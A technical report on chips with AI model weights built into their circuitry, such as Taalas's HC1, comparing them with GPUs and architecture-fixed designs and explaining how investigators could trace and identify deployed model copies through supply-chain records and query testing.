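# AI models built into chips, and tracing deployed copies through the chip supply chain

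## Fixed-model chips, ordinary AI servers and the meaning of tracing a copy

A fixed-model chip is a chip whose circuit contains the learned numbers of one AI model, which no software update can replace. The Canadian startup Taalas showed such a chip in February 2026, with a small language model from Meta in its wiring, and the American chipmaker AMD has since bought the company. Nearly all other AI models are deployed as files that an operator loads into a server's memory, and anyone who has such a file can copy it.

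The difference matters to anyone who must find out where a deployed AI system came from, such as a regulator after an accident or a customer who doubts that a supplier delivered what it promised. Copying a file leaves at most a log entry, which the owner of the machine can delete. A chip was made in a factory and ordered by a buyer. How much this helps depends on what is being traced and how the model got onto the chip.

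### Weights, inference and copies

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly computes which token should come next until the answer is complete. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), a design report from the chip company Exstill, separates a model into its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the structure of the computation. The weights are the numbers that fill in that structure, and they determine what the model does, so two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently if their weights differ.

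A developer sets a model's weights during training, by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples. Running the finished model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Taalas chose, has about eight billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is roughly 16 gigabytes, which takes about 13 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit data-centre link and a little over twenty minutes over a 100-megabit home connection. Meta has published the weights, so anyone can start from the same file.

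A copy of a model is one deployed instance of it: a file like this one running on a server, or a physical chip.

### From design to user

Every AI chip passes through many companies before anyone uses it. Engineers first describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Engineers then send the finished layout to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that a chip project used to take about 18 months to two years, but his team took nine months from the first circuit description to tape-out.

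A mask maker then turns the layout into a mask set, the patterned plates that carry the shapes of the chip's layers. The foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, projects light through each mask onto a silicon disc and treats the disc with chemicals, layer by layer. *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows the resulting layers under a microscope in an old read-only memory chip, where their pattern is also the stored data. The finished disc, or wafer, holds many chips. A packaging company cuts them apart and seals each one in a housing with electrical contacts. A board maker mounts the housing on a card, and a server maker puts several cards in a machine. A data-centre operator buys the machine and often rents it to another company, which offers the public a service through a chat window.

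Few companies do more than one or two of these jobs. OpenAI developed its Jalapeño accelerator with Broadcom, and Celestica is to make the hardware around the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for Taalas's chip, the HC1. The chip sits on a standard plug-in card, and ten cards fit in one server, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

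Tracing depends mainly on where the model enters this sequence. An operator loads the model onto an ordinary accelerator at the very end, and the companies earlier in the sequence don't need to know which model it will be. In a fixed-model chip, the model is already in the masks, so the foundry, the packaging company and everyone after them handle an object that contains it, whether or not they know it.

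### Three grades of hardware

The Nvidia H200 is a general-purpose accelerator, a chip that loads any model's weights from memory and can usually also train models. For every query, these chips feed the weights from fast memory into programmable circuits. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, notes that this lets a single server run thousands of different models. The chip also receives the model's architecture as software, which it executes one operation at a time. Because the same H200 can run Llama and a different model on the same day, its serial number is no evidence of which model it runs.

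Exstill's design, published in November 2026, is an architecture-fixed chip. Its circuits are built for one model architecture, but different weights can be loaded onto it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe a family of models for the chip that differ only in their weights: one drafts text for a larger model to check, another screens prompts for safety, a third works as an agent with tools, and a fourth handles financial questions. Identifying the chip would therefore reveal the architecture but not which of these models it was running. Exstill has not yet had the chip fabricated, and its performance figures are estimates from circuit simulation.

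The HC1 is a fixed-model chip whose only model is Llama 3.1 8B. Putting in another model takes a re-spin, meaning a new version of the chip with some of its masks replaced. *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that this changes two of the chip's more than a hundred layers, and Taalas says it takes two months to go from a new set of weights to working cards. Bajic's launch announcement for Taalas, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, says that users can still set how much text the model takes in at once and can load adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the base model, so two HC1 cards with identical circuits can give different answers to the same question.

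| | General-purpose accelerator (Nvidia H200) | Architecture-fixed chip (Exstill design) | Fixed-model chip (Taalas HC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it run another model? | Yes, any model that fits in its memory | Only a model with the same architecture | No, though adapters can adjust the one it has |
| Can it train a model? | Yes | No, it only generates tokens | No, its base weights cannot change |
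| How does someone make a copy? | Duplicate the file and load it | Duplicate the file and load it | Manufacture another chip |
| How long does that take? | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes, once chips exist | About two months for a new model, on the company's figure |
| Who must take part? | Anyone with the file and access to an accelerator | Anyone with the file and access to such a chip | The holder of the weights, the chip's designer, the foundry, the packaging and board makers, and a buyer |

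The Exstill design limits what a chip can run but, like the H200, doesn't make copies any harder to produce. Of the three, only the HC1 requires each new copy to be manufactured as hardware.

The two months in the HC1 column apply to a model that is new to the platform. A repeat order needs no new masks, but it still needs wafers, packaging and cards, and foundries don't run a line for a single chip. The Next Platform suggests that orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million chips might make sense. At that scale, a great many chips would be identical, so knowing which model they contain would do little to help a tracer tell them apart.

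Model size is the other complication, because one HC1 holds only eight billion weights and a large model has to be spread over many cards. The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 Taalas cards. A copy of such a model would be a set of chips, and a single card would hold only a fraction of it, which could do nothing useful alone.

How many fixed-model chips are ever made will depend on whether they make commercial sense, and the two chip designs assume opposite answers. Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that a chip built for one model is obsolete as soon as the model changes, and that small models change every few months while their jobs stay the same. The Next Platform took the other side in February, arguing that the time between major releases was lengthening and that users had grown attached to particular models. OpenAI's own chip project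 does not fit that view well. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team had used two successive OpenAI models and was moving on to a third in work that began in November 2025. Still, a job like sorting support tickets does not need the newest model, and a chip that does it cheaply could stay in service for years after its model is outdated, so tracing would matter longest for copies on chips like these.

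### Four questions

"Where did this copy come from?" sounds like one question. It is better to split it into four, since each needs different evidence:

1. Which model is it? The answer names the base weights and who trained them, and any adapter on top.
2. Which individual chip is running it? The answer picks out one unit among many of the same design.
3. Through whose hands did it come? The answer lists the designer, the foundry, the sellers and the buyers, ideally in an unbroken chain of custody.
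4. Where is it now? The answer is a place, and with luck a person or company in control there.

A copy's origin consists of who trained the model, who made the hardware copy, and who held it afterwards. For the HC1, this information is split between separate sets of records. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, but because the weights were public, Taalas could build them into a chip "with minimal logistical effort", as Bajic put it. Meta might not appear on any purchase order for the chips.

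The answers can differ in a simple case. Suppose a website that offers free health advice tells a visitor to take a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The site doesn't name a company or model, so when the visitor complains to a regulator, the regulator has only a web address and a page of text to work with.

The regulator's technical staff put questions to the site and conclude from the pattern of its answers that it runs Llama 3.1 8B. That would identify the model but reveal little about what hardware the copy runs on, or whether it is in a data centre or under somebody's desk. An H200 and the HC1 can both run Llama 3.1 8B. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* points out that a compressed version even runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer.

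If a hosting company cooperates, an inspector might find a rack of HC1 cards serving the site. This would identify the base model, because the cards cannot run any other. But the rack holds ten or more cards with the same circuit, and unless the operator kept logs, it may be impossible to tell which card produced the answer. Llama may also not be at fault, because the bad advice could have come from an adapter that the operator loaded as a file, or from standing instructions that the operator placed before the visitor's question. Sales records might lead from Taalas to a first buyer who resold the cards a year ago and has never heard of the website. They would also give a delivery address, which is evidence of where the cards once were.

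Conversely, tracing the chips may not reveal which model was running on them. If police seize a server full of H200s and every serial number matches an invoice, they have the individual chips, a complete list of owners and the location. But the accelerators' memory loses its contents when the server loses power, and the disks may be encrypted.

A fixed-model chip firmly links a physical object to a base model, but only in one direction. Anyone who has the chip knows which base weights it contains, but identifying the weights is not enough to infer the chip, since the same weights also exist as files. Tracing schemes that rely on these chips therefore work well when the search starts from the hardware and poorly when it starts from an output on a screen, as most complaints do.

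### How far the products have come

Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in Toronto in 2023. All three had worked at AMD and then at Tenstorrent, an AI chip company that Ljubisa Bajic had started. They brought out the HC1 with a team of 24 after spending $30 million. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* puts the total raised from investors at about $219 million, of which $169 million came in February 2026.

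Bajic offered the public access to the HC1 over the internet, through a chatbot demonstration and an interface for developers. People who used it therefore dealt with a website, like the visitor in the example above. heise online called the chip a technology demonstrator and noted that Taalas had announced no price.

Taalas planned two more products. A mid-sized reasoning model, still on the HC1 platform, was due in its laboratories in spring 2026. A leading-edge model was to follow on a denser second-generation platform, HC2, with deployment in winter. HC2 is meant to hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a leading-edge model would again need several chips. In August SiliconANGLE still described HC2 as forthcoming, and Taalas's product page lists only the "HC1 Technology Demonstrator".

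On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD reported the deal's completion on 17 November, according to the Korean article *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The article cites AMD's quarterly report for the price of about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on conditions. Anyone who wants Taalas's records of who received an HC1 card will presumably now have to ask AMD.

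No fixed-model chip for language models appears to be on general sale as of early December 2026. AMD has said that it will build Taalas's technology into its own line of accelerators and combine it with its Instinct GPUs, but it has not said which products will contain the technology or when they will ship, according to the Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs, rather than specialised chips, to keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models, according to remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*. If she is right, most copies of AI models will continue to be files rather than chips.

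AMD may not sell chips like the HC1. In *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), the analyst firm Futurum doubts that the line will continue in its current form. It thinks AMD may have wanted the two-month design process more than the product, and that the result could be a GPU with one section tailored to a customer's model. If that section held a model's weights, the division into three grades would no longer hold. The chip would have one model in its wiring and could load others from memory, so identifying the chip would not show which model had produced an answer.

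## How a model's weights are built into a chip

A language model uses nearly all of its weights to produce each token. A GPU's processor has no room for billions of weights, so they are stored in memory chips beside it, and the GPU reads them again for each token. Building the weights into the circuit removes the need to read them from memory.

The reading sets a ceiling on how fast a GPU can answer one user. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, and the H200's memory delivers at most 4.8 terabytes a second:

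4.8 TB per second ÷ 16 GB per token = 300 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic would not help, because the arithmetic circuits would just wait longer for the next weights. Taalas's figures are consistent with this calculation. Taalas says the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, and AI Central reports a claimed 74-fold advantage over the H200, which implies about 230 tokens a second for the GPU.

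The comparison somewhat overstates the HC1's advantage. The ceiling of 300 tokens per second applies to one conversation, but operators normally run many at once on the same GPU. The GPU then reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of every conversation, so its total output is many times higher. The HC1 also uses 3-bit and 6-bit weights, so part of its lead over a 16-bit GPU comes from lower precision rather than the wiring. At 4 bits per weight, the H200 would read only 4 gigabytes per token and its ceiling would rise to 1,200 tokens per second, though the HC1's 17,000 is still about fourteen times that.

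Fetching weights also uses energy. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, calculates that reading the seven billion weights of a model from the kind of low-power memory that phones use takes about 2.2 joules per token, not counting the arithmetic.

### Read-only memory that multiplies

The HC1 descends from read-only memory (ROM), an old kind of memory whose contents are set at the factory. Computer History Museum's *1965* describes the early versions as a grid of row and column wires, where a diode at a crossing represents one binary digit and a missing diode represents the other. Sylvania made a 256-bit ROM for Honeywell in 1965 and programmed it one bit at a time by scratching through tiny metal links. In the same year, General Microelectronics put the data into a custom mask, so the ordinary printing process wrote all 1,024 bits of its memory. A ROM cell can be a single diode,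 which makes ROM the densest and cheapest semiconductor memory per bit.

*Two dies in one package* shows an old chip under a microscope. Each 1 appears as an oval bubble where the insulating oxide is thin, which brings the metal strip above close enough to the silicon to form a transistor. Where the oxide is thick, the strip has no effect. A mask determines where the thin spots go, so the manufacturer can store different data by changing only that mask.

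Storing the weights in a plain ROM would avoid fetching them from outside memory, but a circuit would still have to read out each weight and carry it to a multiplier. A fixed-model chip combines the storage and the multiplication. Tiny Tapeout's *Baked-Weights Shakespeare GPT* describes a very small example that writes imitation Shakespeare one character at a time. Its 22,400 weights can each be −1, 0 or +1, and they occupy 4,480 bytes of ROM. The circuit adds the input to a running total if the weight is +1, subtracts it if the weight is −1, and skips it if the weight is 0. The design therefore needs no multiplier, and it cannot load other weights.

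The HC1 does something similar with 8 billion weights. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that the chip pairs a ROM "recall fabric" with SRAM, the rewritable memory found on most processors. Bajic added that a single transistor stores four bits and also does the associated multiplication, but would not explain how. *Ankhdjet* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for designing such chips, finds an array of one-transistor ROM cells in Taalas's patent filing.

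A single transistor could multiply by selecting a product that the chip has already computed. This would fit the description, but it is only a guess at what Taalas does. A four-bit weight can have only sixteen values, so the chip could multiply each incoming number x by all sixteen and put the products on sixteen wires. Each weight would then be one transistor connected to the wire that carries its product. Thousands of weights in a model need to multiply the same x, so they could all share the sixteen multipliers.

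TSMC makes the HC1 on its 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and has 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than seven transistors per weight, counting the SRAM and everything else on the chip.

To fit the model into this space, Taalas had to round the weights. Three bits allow 8 values and six bits allow 64, compared with 65,536 for the 16-bit numbers in Meta's published file. Bajic concedes that this costs some quality compared with a GPU, and says that the second-generation platform will use a standard 4-bit format. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are developing a rival chip, cite an outside estimate that the HC1 answers about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights. Because of the rounding, the numbers in an HC1 differ from those in Meta's file, so someone tracing a chip would need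 to know how Taalas converted the weights to compare the two directly.

Taalas's claim of about 17,000 tokens a second looks roughly right, though the speed figures come mostly from the company, which ran the published benchmark in its own laboratory. People who tried the public demonstration usually got slightly lower numbers. The reviewer in CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* saw 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second for typical questions and nearly 20,000 for "what is 2+2?". A request for a 100-page book produced only a 14-chapter outline, in 0.064 seconds. The reviewer's figures came from the demonstration's own counter, but a thousand tokens appearing at once is hard to fake. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens a second, depending on conditions.

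A card draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts. Unlike a GPU, the chip doesn't need to group users together to be efficient, because it runs each conversation so fast.

### Multipliers for one constant

Li proposes a different circuit. A multiplier in a GPU must handle any two numbers, but if one of them never changes, a much smaller circuit is enough. Some binary multiplications need only wiring. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, which a chip can do by connecting each wire one position over. Multiplying by 8 moves the digits three places to the left, and dividing by 4 moves them two places to the right.

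Other constants need a little work. The number 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, so a circuit could compute 7x with two additions, but it is cheaper to use one subtraction:

7x = 8x − x

A weight of 0.375 takes one addition:

0.375x = x/4 + x/8

Li counts 16 logic gates for this circuit and about 250 for a general multiplier. A weight of zero needs no circuit, so Li would also set any weight smaller than 1/64 to zero, which typically removes 15 to 25 percent of the weights. This saves space but slightly changes the model.

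The arithmetic is sound, and chip designers have long used it. Li also claims that a whole language model would fit on a cheap chip this way, with a separate circuit for every weight, but Li's own figures are evidence against this.

For each weight, Li reports 243 gates for a unit that multiplies by a fixed weight and adds the result to a total, against 1,180 for a general unit, a 4.85-fold reduction. Elsewhere, Li gives only 200 to 300 gates for a general 8-bit multiplier. With the same adder and register as the fixed unit, the general unit would have 287 to 387 gates, and the reduction would be only 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold.

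The area estimate is worse. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Li adds up the space as follows:

| Step | Area |
|---|---|
| 4.4 billion bits at 0.12 square micrometres each | 528 mm² |
| Plus 40 percent for wiring | 739 mm² |
| Plus 15 percent for control circuits | 850 mm² |
| Final area that Li states | 520 mm² |

The only explanation given for the drop in the last row is the phrase "optimized synthesis". The final figure is smaller than the first, so it leaves too little room even for the bits, let alone the wires. The projected price of $52 per chip depends on that final figure. At 850 square millimetres, only about half as many chips would fit on a wafer, and each would be larger than an HC1 while holding about a seventh of the weights. Li concedes that the bits and their wiring together might take up three times the space of the bits alone, rather than 1.4 times. With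 the control circuits, TinyLlama would then take up about 1,800 square millimetres.

A more basic problem is that this sum is for the wrong circuit, because 0.12 square micrometres per bit is the density of a ROM. If 1.1 billion weights each had a 243-gate unit, the chip would need about 267 billion gates, or roughly a trillion transistors. The HC1 has a twentieth as many transistors, on a far more modern process.

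Li tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic a designer can reconfigure. For a single artificial neuron with 64 inputs, the version with hardwired weights used 788 logic blocks, and the version with general multipliers used 1,425, or 1.81 times as many. Li then tried a complete small network of 16,384 weights. The ordinary version used 11,309 blocks and ran on the FPGA, but the hardwired version needed 170,502, about 15 times as many, and did not fit.

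The block counts suggest an explanation for these seemingly contradictory results. At the single-neuron rate, a general multiplier for each of the 16,384 weights would take about 365,000 blocks. The ordinary network used 11,309, so it must have had far fewer multipliers than weights and reused them. A hardwired circuit can't do that, because each of its multipliers can multiply by only one number. It uses fewer blocks than a design with one general multiplier per weight, but hardly anyone builds those. Its advantage over the ordinary network is speed, because it can apply every weight at once.

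The test network needed 3.2 times the logic available on the test FPGA, which Li takes as evidence that the idea needs custom chips. Li estimates that TinyLlama would need about 16 times the FPGA's logic. That is only five times as much as the test network needed, even though TinyLlama has some 67,000 times as many weights. The prototype is evidence that a fixed multiplier is smaller than a general one, but not that a language model built this way would fit on a chip.

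### Sorting the inputs by weight

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences faced the same problem and found a way to avoid it. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* describes their design, called HNLPU, for GPT-oss 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They first calculated how much chip area the model would need if each weight had its own fixed multiplier and adder. At more than 200 transistors per weight, the model would cover 176,000 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process. No lithography machine can print a chip that large, so the designers would have to split the model across more than 200 chips.

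In an ordinary product with many chips, one mask set can print all of them. Here each chip would hold different weights and so need its own mask set, at around $30 million per set. The masks alone would cost about $6 billion in total.

The way around this relies on school algebra. Suppose a neuron multiplies three of its inputs, x, y and z, by the same weight a. Then

ax + ay + az = a(x + y + z)

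and one multiplication does the work of three. With so few possible weights, this situation is the normal one. GPT-oss uses 4-bit weights, so there are sixteen possible values, while a neuron in the model has 2,880 inputs. On average 180 inputs share each value.

The circuit for one neuron therefore has sixteen regions, one for each value, and it works like this:

1. A wire carries each input to the region for its weight. If the weight of input number 500 is 3, its wire ends in the region for 3.
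2. The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the smallest. Each region counts how many of its wires carry a 1.
3. Each region multiplies its count by its own value, which needs only one small fixed multiplier.
4. An adder combines the sixteen results, and the circuit adds up the contributions of successive digits.

The neuron now has 16 multipliers instead of 2,880. No memory cell holds the weights, because each wire's destination encodes its weight. To change input 500's weight from 3 to 5, a designer would route its wire to another region.

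Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a block of 131,072 weights. Giving each weight its own fixed multiplier took 14.3 times the area of the SRAM needed to store the weights. Sorting the inputs by wire took 0.95 times the SRAM's area, including the arithmetic, which the SRAM figure leaves out. The first result is further evidence against Li's design.

The method also reduces the cost of the masks. In a modern chip, metal wiring layers are stacked above the transistors and numbered upwards from M0. The lowest layers have the finest details and need extreme ultraviolet light, which requires masks that cost five to eight times as much as conventional ones. Liu and colleagues put the weight-carrying wires only in layers M8 to M11, where conventional light is enough. Everything below M8 is identical on all chips.

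The counting circuits have to suit any model because they are fixed before anyone knows how many inputs will go to each region. The design therefore gives each neuron 106 small counters, each with room for 32 inputs. Ninety would be enough for 2,880 inputs if all were full, and the other 16 allow for one partly empty counter in each region.

The whole of GPT-oss 120B then fits on 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. Of about 70 masks, 60 are common to all of them. The remaining ten differ from chip to chip, which makes 160 masks that carry weights. The estimated costs are:

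| | Masks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chips with a full mask set each | $480 million | not estimated |
| First version with 60 shared masks | $65 million | $184 million |
| Re-spin with new weights | $37 million | $44.3 million |

The total for the first version includes wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs and software. Using the same method, Liu and colleagues estimate that a first version would cost $38 million for Llama 3 8B and $462 million for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. The Llama estimate is at least plausible, given Taalas's figure of $30 million for the HC1.

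Liu and colleagues wrote out the main circuits, used commercial design software to lay them out for a 5-nanometre process, and simulated how 16 chips would work together, but they did not build a chip. The layout passed the standard checks for printing rules and correct wiring, so the method seems feasible. The prices are estimates, though, and nobody knows how many of the chips would have manufacturing defects. Liu and colleagues list protection against such defects as future work.

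The system's speed advantage over an Nvidia H100 is probably much smaller than the claimed 5,555 times, though it may still be large. The simulated total of 249,960 tokens a second covers up to 216 conversations at once, or fewer than 1,200 tokens a second for each. The comparison uses 45 tokens a second for the H100, which is close to what it would manage for one user if it read the whole 60-gigabyte model for every token. A busy server would share each reading among many users, so its total would be higher.

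### The price of keeping weights programmable

Demand for fixed-model chips depends partly on how much companies gain by giving up the ability to load new weights. If the gain is small, an architecture-fixed chip like Exstill's is the better buy, and models will still be copied as files.

*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) directly compares two versions of circuits for small image-generating models, one with hardwired weights and one that can be loaded with the weights of any model of the same architecture. For the smaller circuit, the programmable version needed 6.8 times as many switching elements as the hardwired one. For a larger circuit that draws handwritten digits, it needed 11 times as many, 31 million instead of 2.8 million. These figures cover only the logic. Storing the weights would take another 2 to 3 million elements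 for the larger circuit.

If a weight is fixed, the design software can remove every part of the circuit that the weight doesn't use. A programmable circuit has to keep those parts because its next weight might use them.

However, this is superconducting electronics, which runs a few degrees above absolute zero and needs an exceptional amount of hardware for memory. On ordinary silicon, storing the weights in memory instead of hardwiring them probably adds less. SRAM usually takes six transistors per bit, so a 3-bit weight would need 18, and 8 billion weights would need 144 billion transistors for storage alone. The entire HC1 has 53 billion. That suggests the SRAM version would need around three times as many transistors, or more once the arithmetic is included. The HNLPU comparison suggests a smaller difference, since its hardwired block was only 5 percent smaller than the SRAM, but the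 hardwired block also did the arithmetic in that space without having to read anything out.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa argue that much of a GPU's waste comes from running the model's architecture as software, so an architecture-fixed chip keeps most of the benefit of a fixed-model chip. Their evidence comes only from simulations, whereas the HC1 has been built. A measured comparison of the two kinds of chip, using the same model and manufacturing process, would settle the question, but none exists yet.

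### What stays changeable on an HC1

The HC1 is a fixed-model chip, but its SRAM holds the data that has to change during use, and the operator controls some of that data.

The most important item is the adapter. In a language model, a layer multiplies its input x by a large table of weights W. An adapter adds a correction from two much thinner tables, A and B:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

On an HC1, W is in the metal, and A and B are in SRAM. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter that reduces the input to 16 numbers between A and B needs only 131,072 weights, less than one percent as many. Yet it affects every output of the layer, and a developer can train it to change the model's tone or specialist knowledge, or to undo some of its refusals.

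The SRAM also holds the context memory. As a model processes a conversation, it computes intermediate results for each token and stores them to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new word. For Llama 3.1 8B, these take about 128 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. Taalas measured its speeds with roughly a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output. At 16-bit precision, those 2,000 tokens would fill a quarter of a gigabyte, and SRAM of that size would use about 13 billion transistors, a quarter of the chip's total. That presumably puts tight limits on the context length, the operator's setting for how much text the model can process at once.

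| On an HC1 | Location | Can the operator change it? | After the power goes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Metal layers | No | Unchanged |
| Adapter | SRAM | Yes, by loading another | Lost from the chip, though the server may keep the file |
| Context memory | SRAM | Yes, it changes with every token | Lost |
| Context length | A setting | Yes | Recoverable only if the server recorded it |

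The operator's standing instructions pass through the context memory like any other text and are never built into the chip. An investigator who unplugs and removes an HC1 therefore has the base model but loses the adapter, the instructions and the conversation, unless the server kept them.

Other designs differ in which parts can be changed. HNLPU has no adapters yet, though Liu and colleagues list them as future work. It keeps the model's embedding tables, the weights that turn each token into the model's internal form, in ordinary memory outside the chip, where an operator could presumably replace them. Li's chip would have no rewritable memory for context. The computer it is plugged into would store the context and make the final choice of each token. A claim that a model's weights are in the chip can therefore mean all of them or almost all of them, and anyone relying on it should check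 which.

### The masks that carry the model

The weights of a fixed-model chip are data until the mask maker builds them into the masks. The chip's designer rounds the weights in the developer's file to the few values that the circuit allows, then runs software that turns each weight into a connection at a certain place. The software produces a layout file, which goes to the mask maker. Anyone who holds either file could copy it like any other file.

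Only a small part of the mask set depends on the model. SiliconANGLE reported that two metal layers differ between models on the HC1, and on HNLPU ten masks per chip do. The rest of the chip would be the same for any model on the platform, so a foundry could in principle process wafers up to the last common layer, store them, and add the weights when an order comes in. Liu and colleagues plan for this and compare it to a 1990s practice in which manufacturers made wafers full of unconnected logic gates and wired them up later for each customer.

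A half-finished wafer of this kind is not yet a copy of any model. Counting such wafers would show how many chips a company could make. To learn which model went into them, a tracer would need the order for the masks that carry the weights and the foundry's record of which wafers it printed with those masks. A tracer could also identify the model from the masks, without running the chip, if they could work out which pattern corresponds to which weights.

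*Ankhdjet* describes a tool that converts a file of weights, each −1, 0 or +1, into the layout for a ROM that computes with them. The tool and the manufacturing rules it follows are public, so anyone can generate the same layout from the same weights. An inspector could use such a tool to generate the layout from a developer's file and compare it with the masks at the foundry. The tool targets an old manufacturing process with large features, which is suitable only for small models. Taalas converts the weights for its HC1 chip with in-house tools, so an inspector would need the company's help to make the same comparison.

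The mask order for an HC1 would appear at most two months before delivery, if Taalas's figure of two months from new weights to working cards is right. Willison (2026) doubted the figure in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noting that the model in the chip dated from July 2024, about nineteen months before the launch, and presuming a long lead time. Taalas was still developing the platform for much of that period, so the gap doesn't refute the figure, but a platform's first model can't be used to confirm it either. A fairer test would be to measure the time between the release of a second model's weights and the first HC1 cards that contain them.

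## Finding out which model a chip or an online service is running

An investigator who holds a fixed-model chip can identify its base model with near certainty by checking its part number and comparing its answers with those of a known chip. Someone who can only use a website has to infer the model from the text it returns, which also depends on the operator's settings and instructions. Current methods can often do this with a few hundred questions, but they are much better at telling apart models from different companies than closely related models.

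### With the chip in hand

The part number is on the chip's package, and a plug-in card also reports a maker code and a device code to its computer. To identify the model from these codes, an investigator needs the manufacturer's record of which mask set each part number refers to and which weights went into the masks. For the HC1, the investigator would have to ask AMD. The record has to be precise because two chips with different models could look the same from outside.

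A seller can relabel a chip, so the investigator should also run it. The investigator sends identical input to the suspect chip and to a reference chip with a known model, then compares the answers token by token. Both chips need the same context length, no adapter and a temperature of zero, at which a model always gives its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, the software picks tokens partly at random.

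Suppose a rival model gives the same next token as the reference on 90 percent of prompts. The chance that it matches on 200 independent prompts is

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007

or about 7 in 10 billion. This figure depends heavily on the 90 percent. A lightly retrained version of the same model might agree with the reference on 99 percent of prompts, and it would pass the test 13 percent of the time. The prompts must also be independent, since 200 ways of asking for the capital of France are hardly better than one.

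The investigator can make the test stricter by choosing prompts for which the reference model's two best tokens are almost tied, because a small change in the weights can then change which token the model picks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues looked for such prompts on commercial services in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). If a prompt produced a near-tie at one provider, the odds that it produced one at another provider of the same model were 2.4 times as high as otherwise. For a different model, they were only 1.07 times as high, so near-ties are largely specific to the model.

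An adapter would also change the answers, and it disappears when the power goes off, so the investigator should query the system before unplugging anything. A sensible order is to send the prompts through the website, send them directly to the running card, copy the server's disks, then restart the card without an adapter and send the prompts again.

| Where the prompts go | What can affect the answers |
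|---|---|
| The website | Base weights, adapter, standing instructions, temperature, filters |
| The running card, directly | Base weights and adapter |
| The card after a restart with no adapter | Base weights |

If the card answers differently after the restart, an adapter was probably active before. If the website's answers differ from the card's, the operator's software is the likely cause. The copied disks may contain the adapter file and the instructions, and some servers could also provide a signed report of what they had loaded. Other fixed-model chips will probably need the same procedure, since *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes a chip that combines read-only weights with adapters.

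A match with the reference identifies the model but not the individual chip, for which the investigator would need a hardware fingerprint.

### How repeatable the answers are

The calculation above assumes that a genuine copy always matches the reference. If it matches on only 98 percent of prompts, it would match on all 200 less than 2 percent of the time, so the investigator has to allow some mismatches. If up to ten are allowed, the test wrongly rejects about 1 genuine copy in 400, and the rival that agrees on 90 percent of prompts now passes about 1 time in 120.

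Models on GPUs do vary like this, even at temperature zero, because computers round. Take a machine that keeps only three significant digits:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

In the first sum, rounding removes each 4 as it is added. In the second, the two 4s make 8, which is enough to round up. To compute each number in a model, a GPU adds thousands of products in an order that depends on the GPU and the software. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the output then continues from different text. Rounding therefore has the most effect on the prompts that best distinguish similar models.

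In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test calculations on three kinds of Nvidia GPU. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three, even at 32-bit precision. When they fixed the order of the additions, each calculation gave bit-identical results on all three.

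The order can also change from minute to minute on a single GPU. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides the sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this as a common reason services' outputs vary at temperature zero, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different tokens when run in a batch than when run alone.

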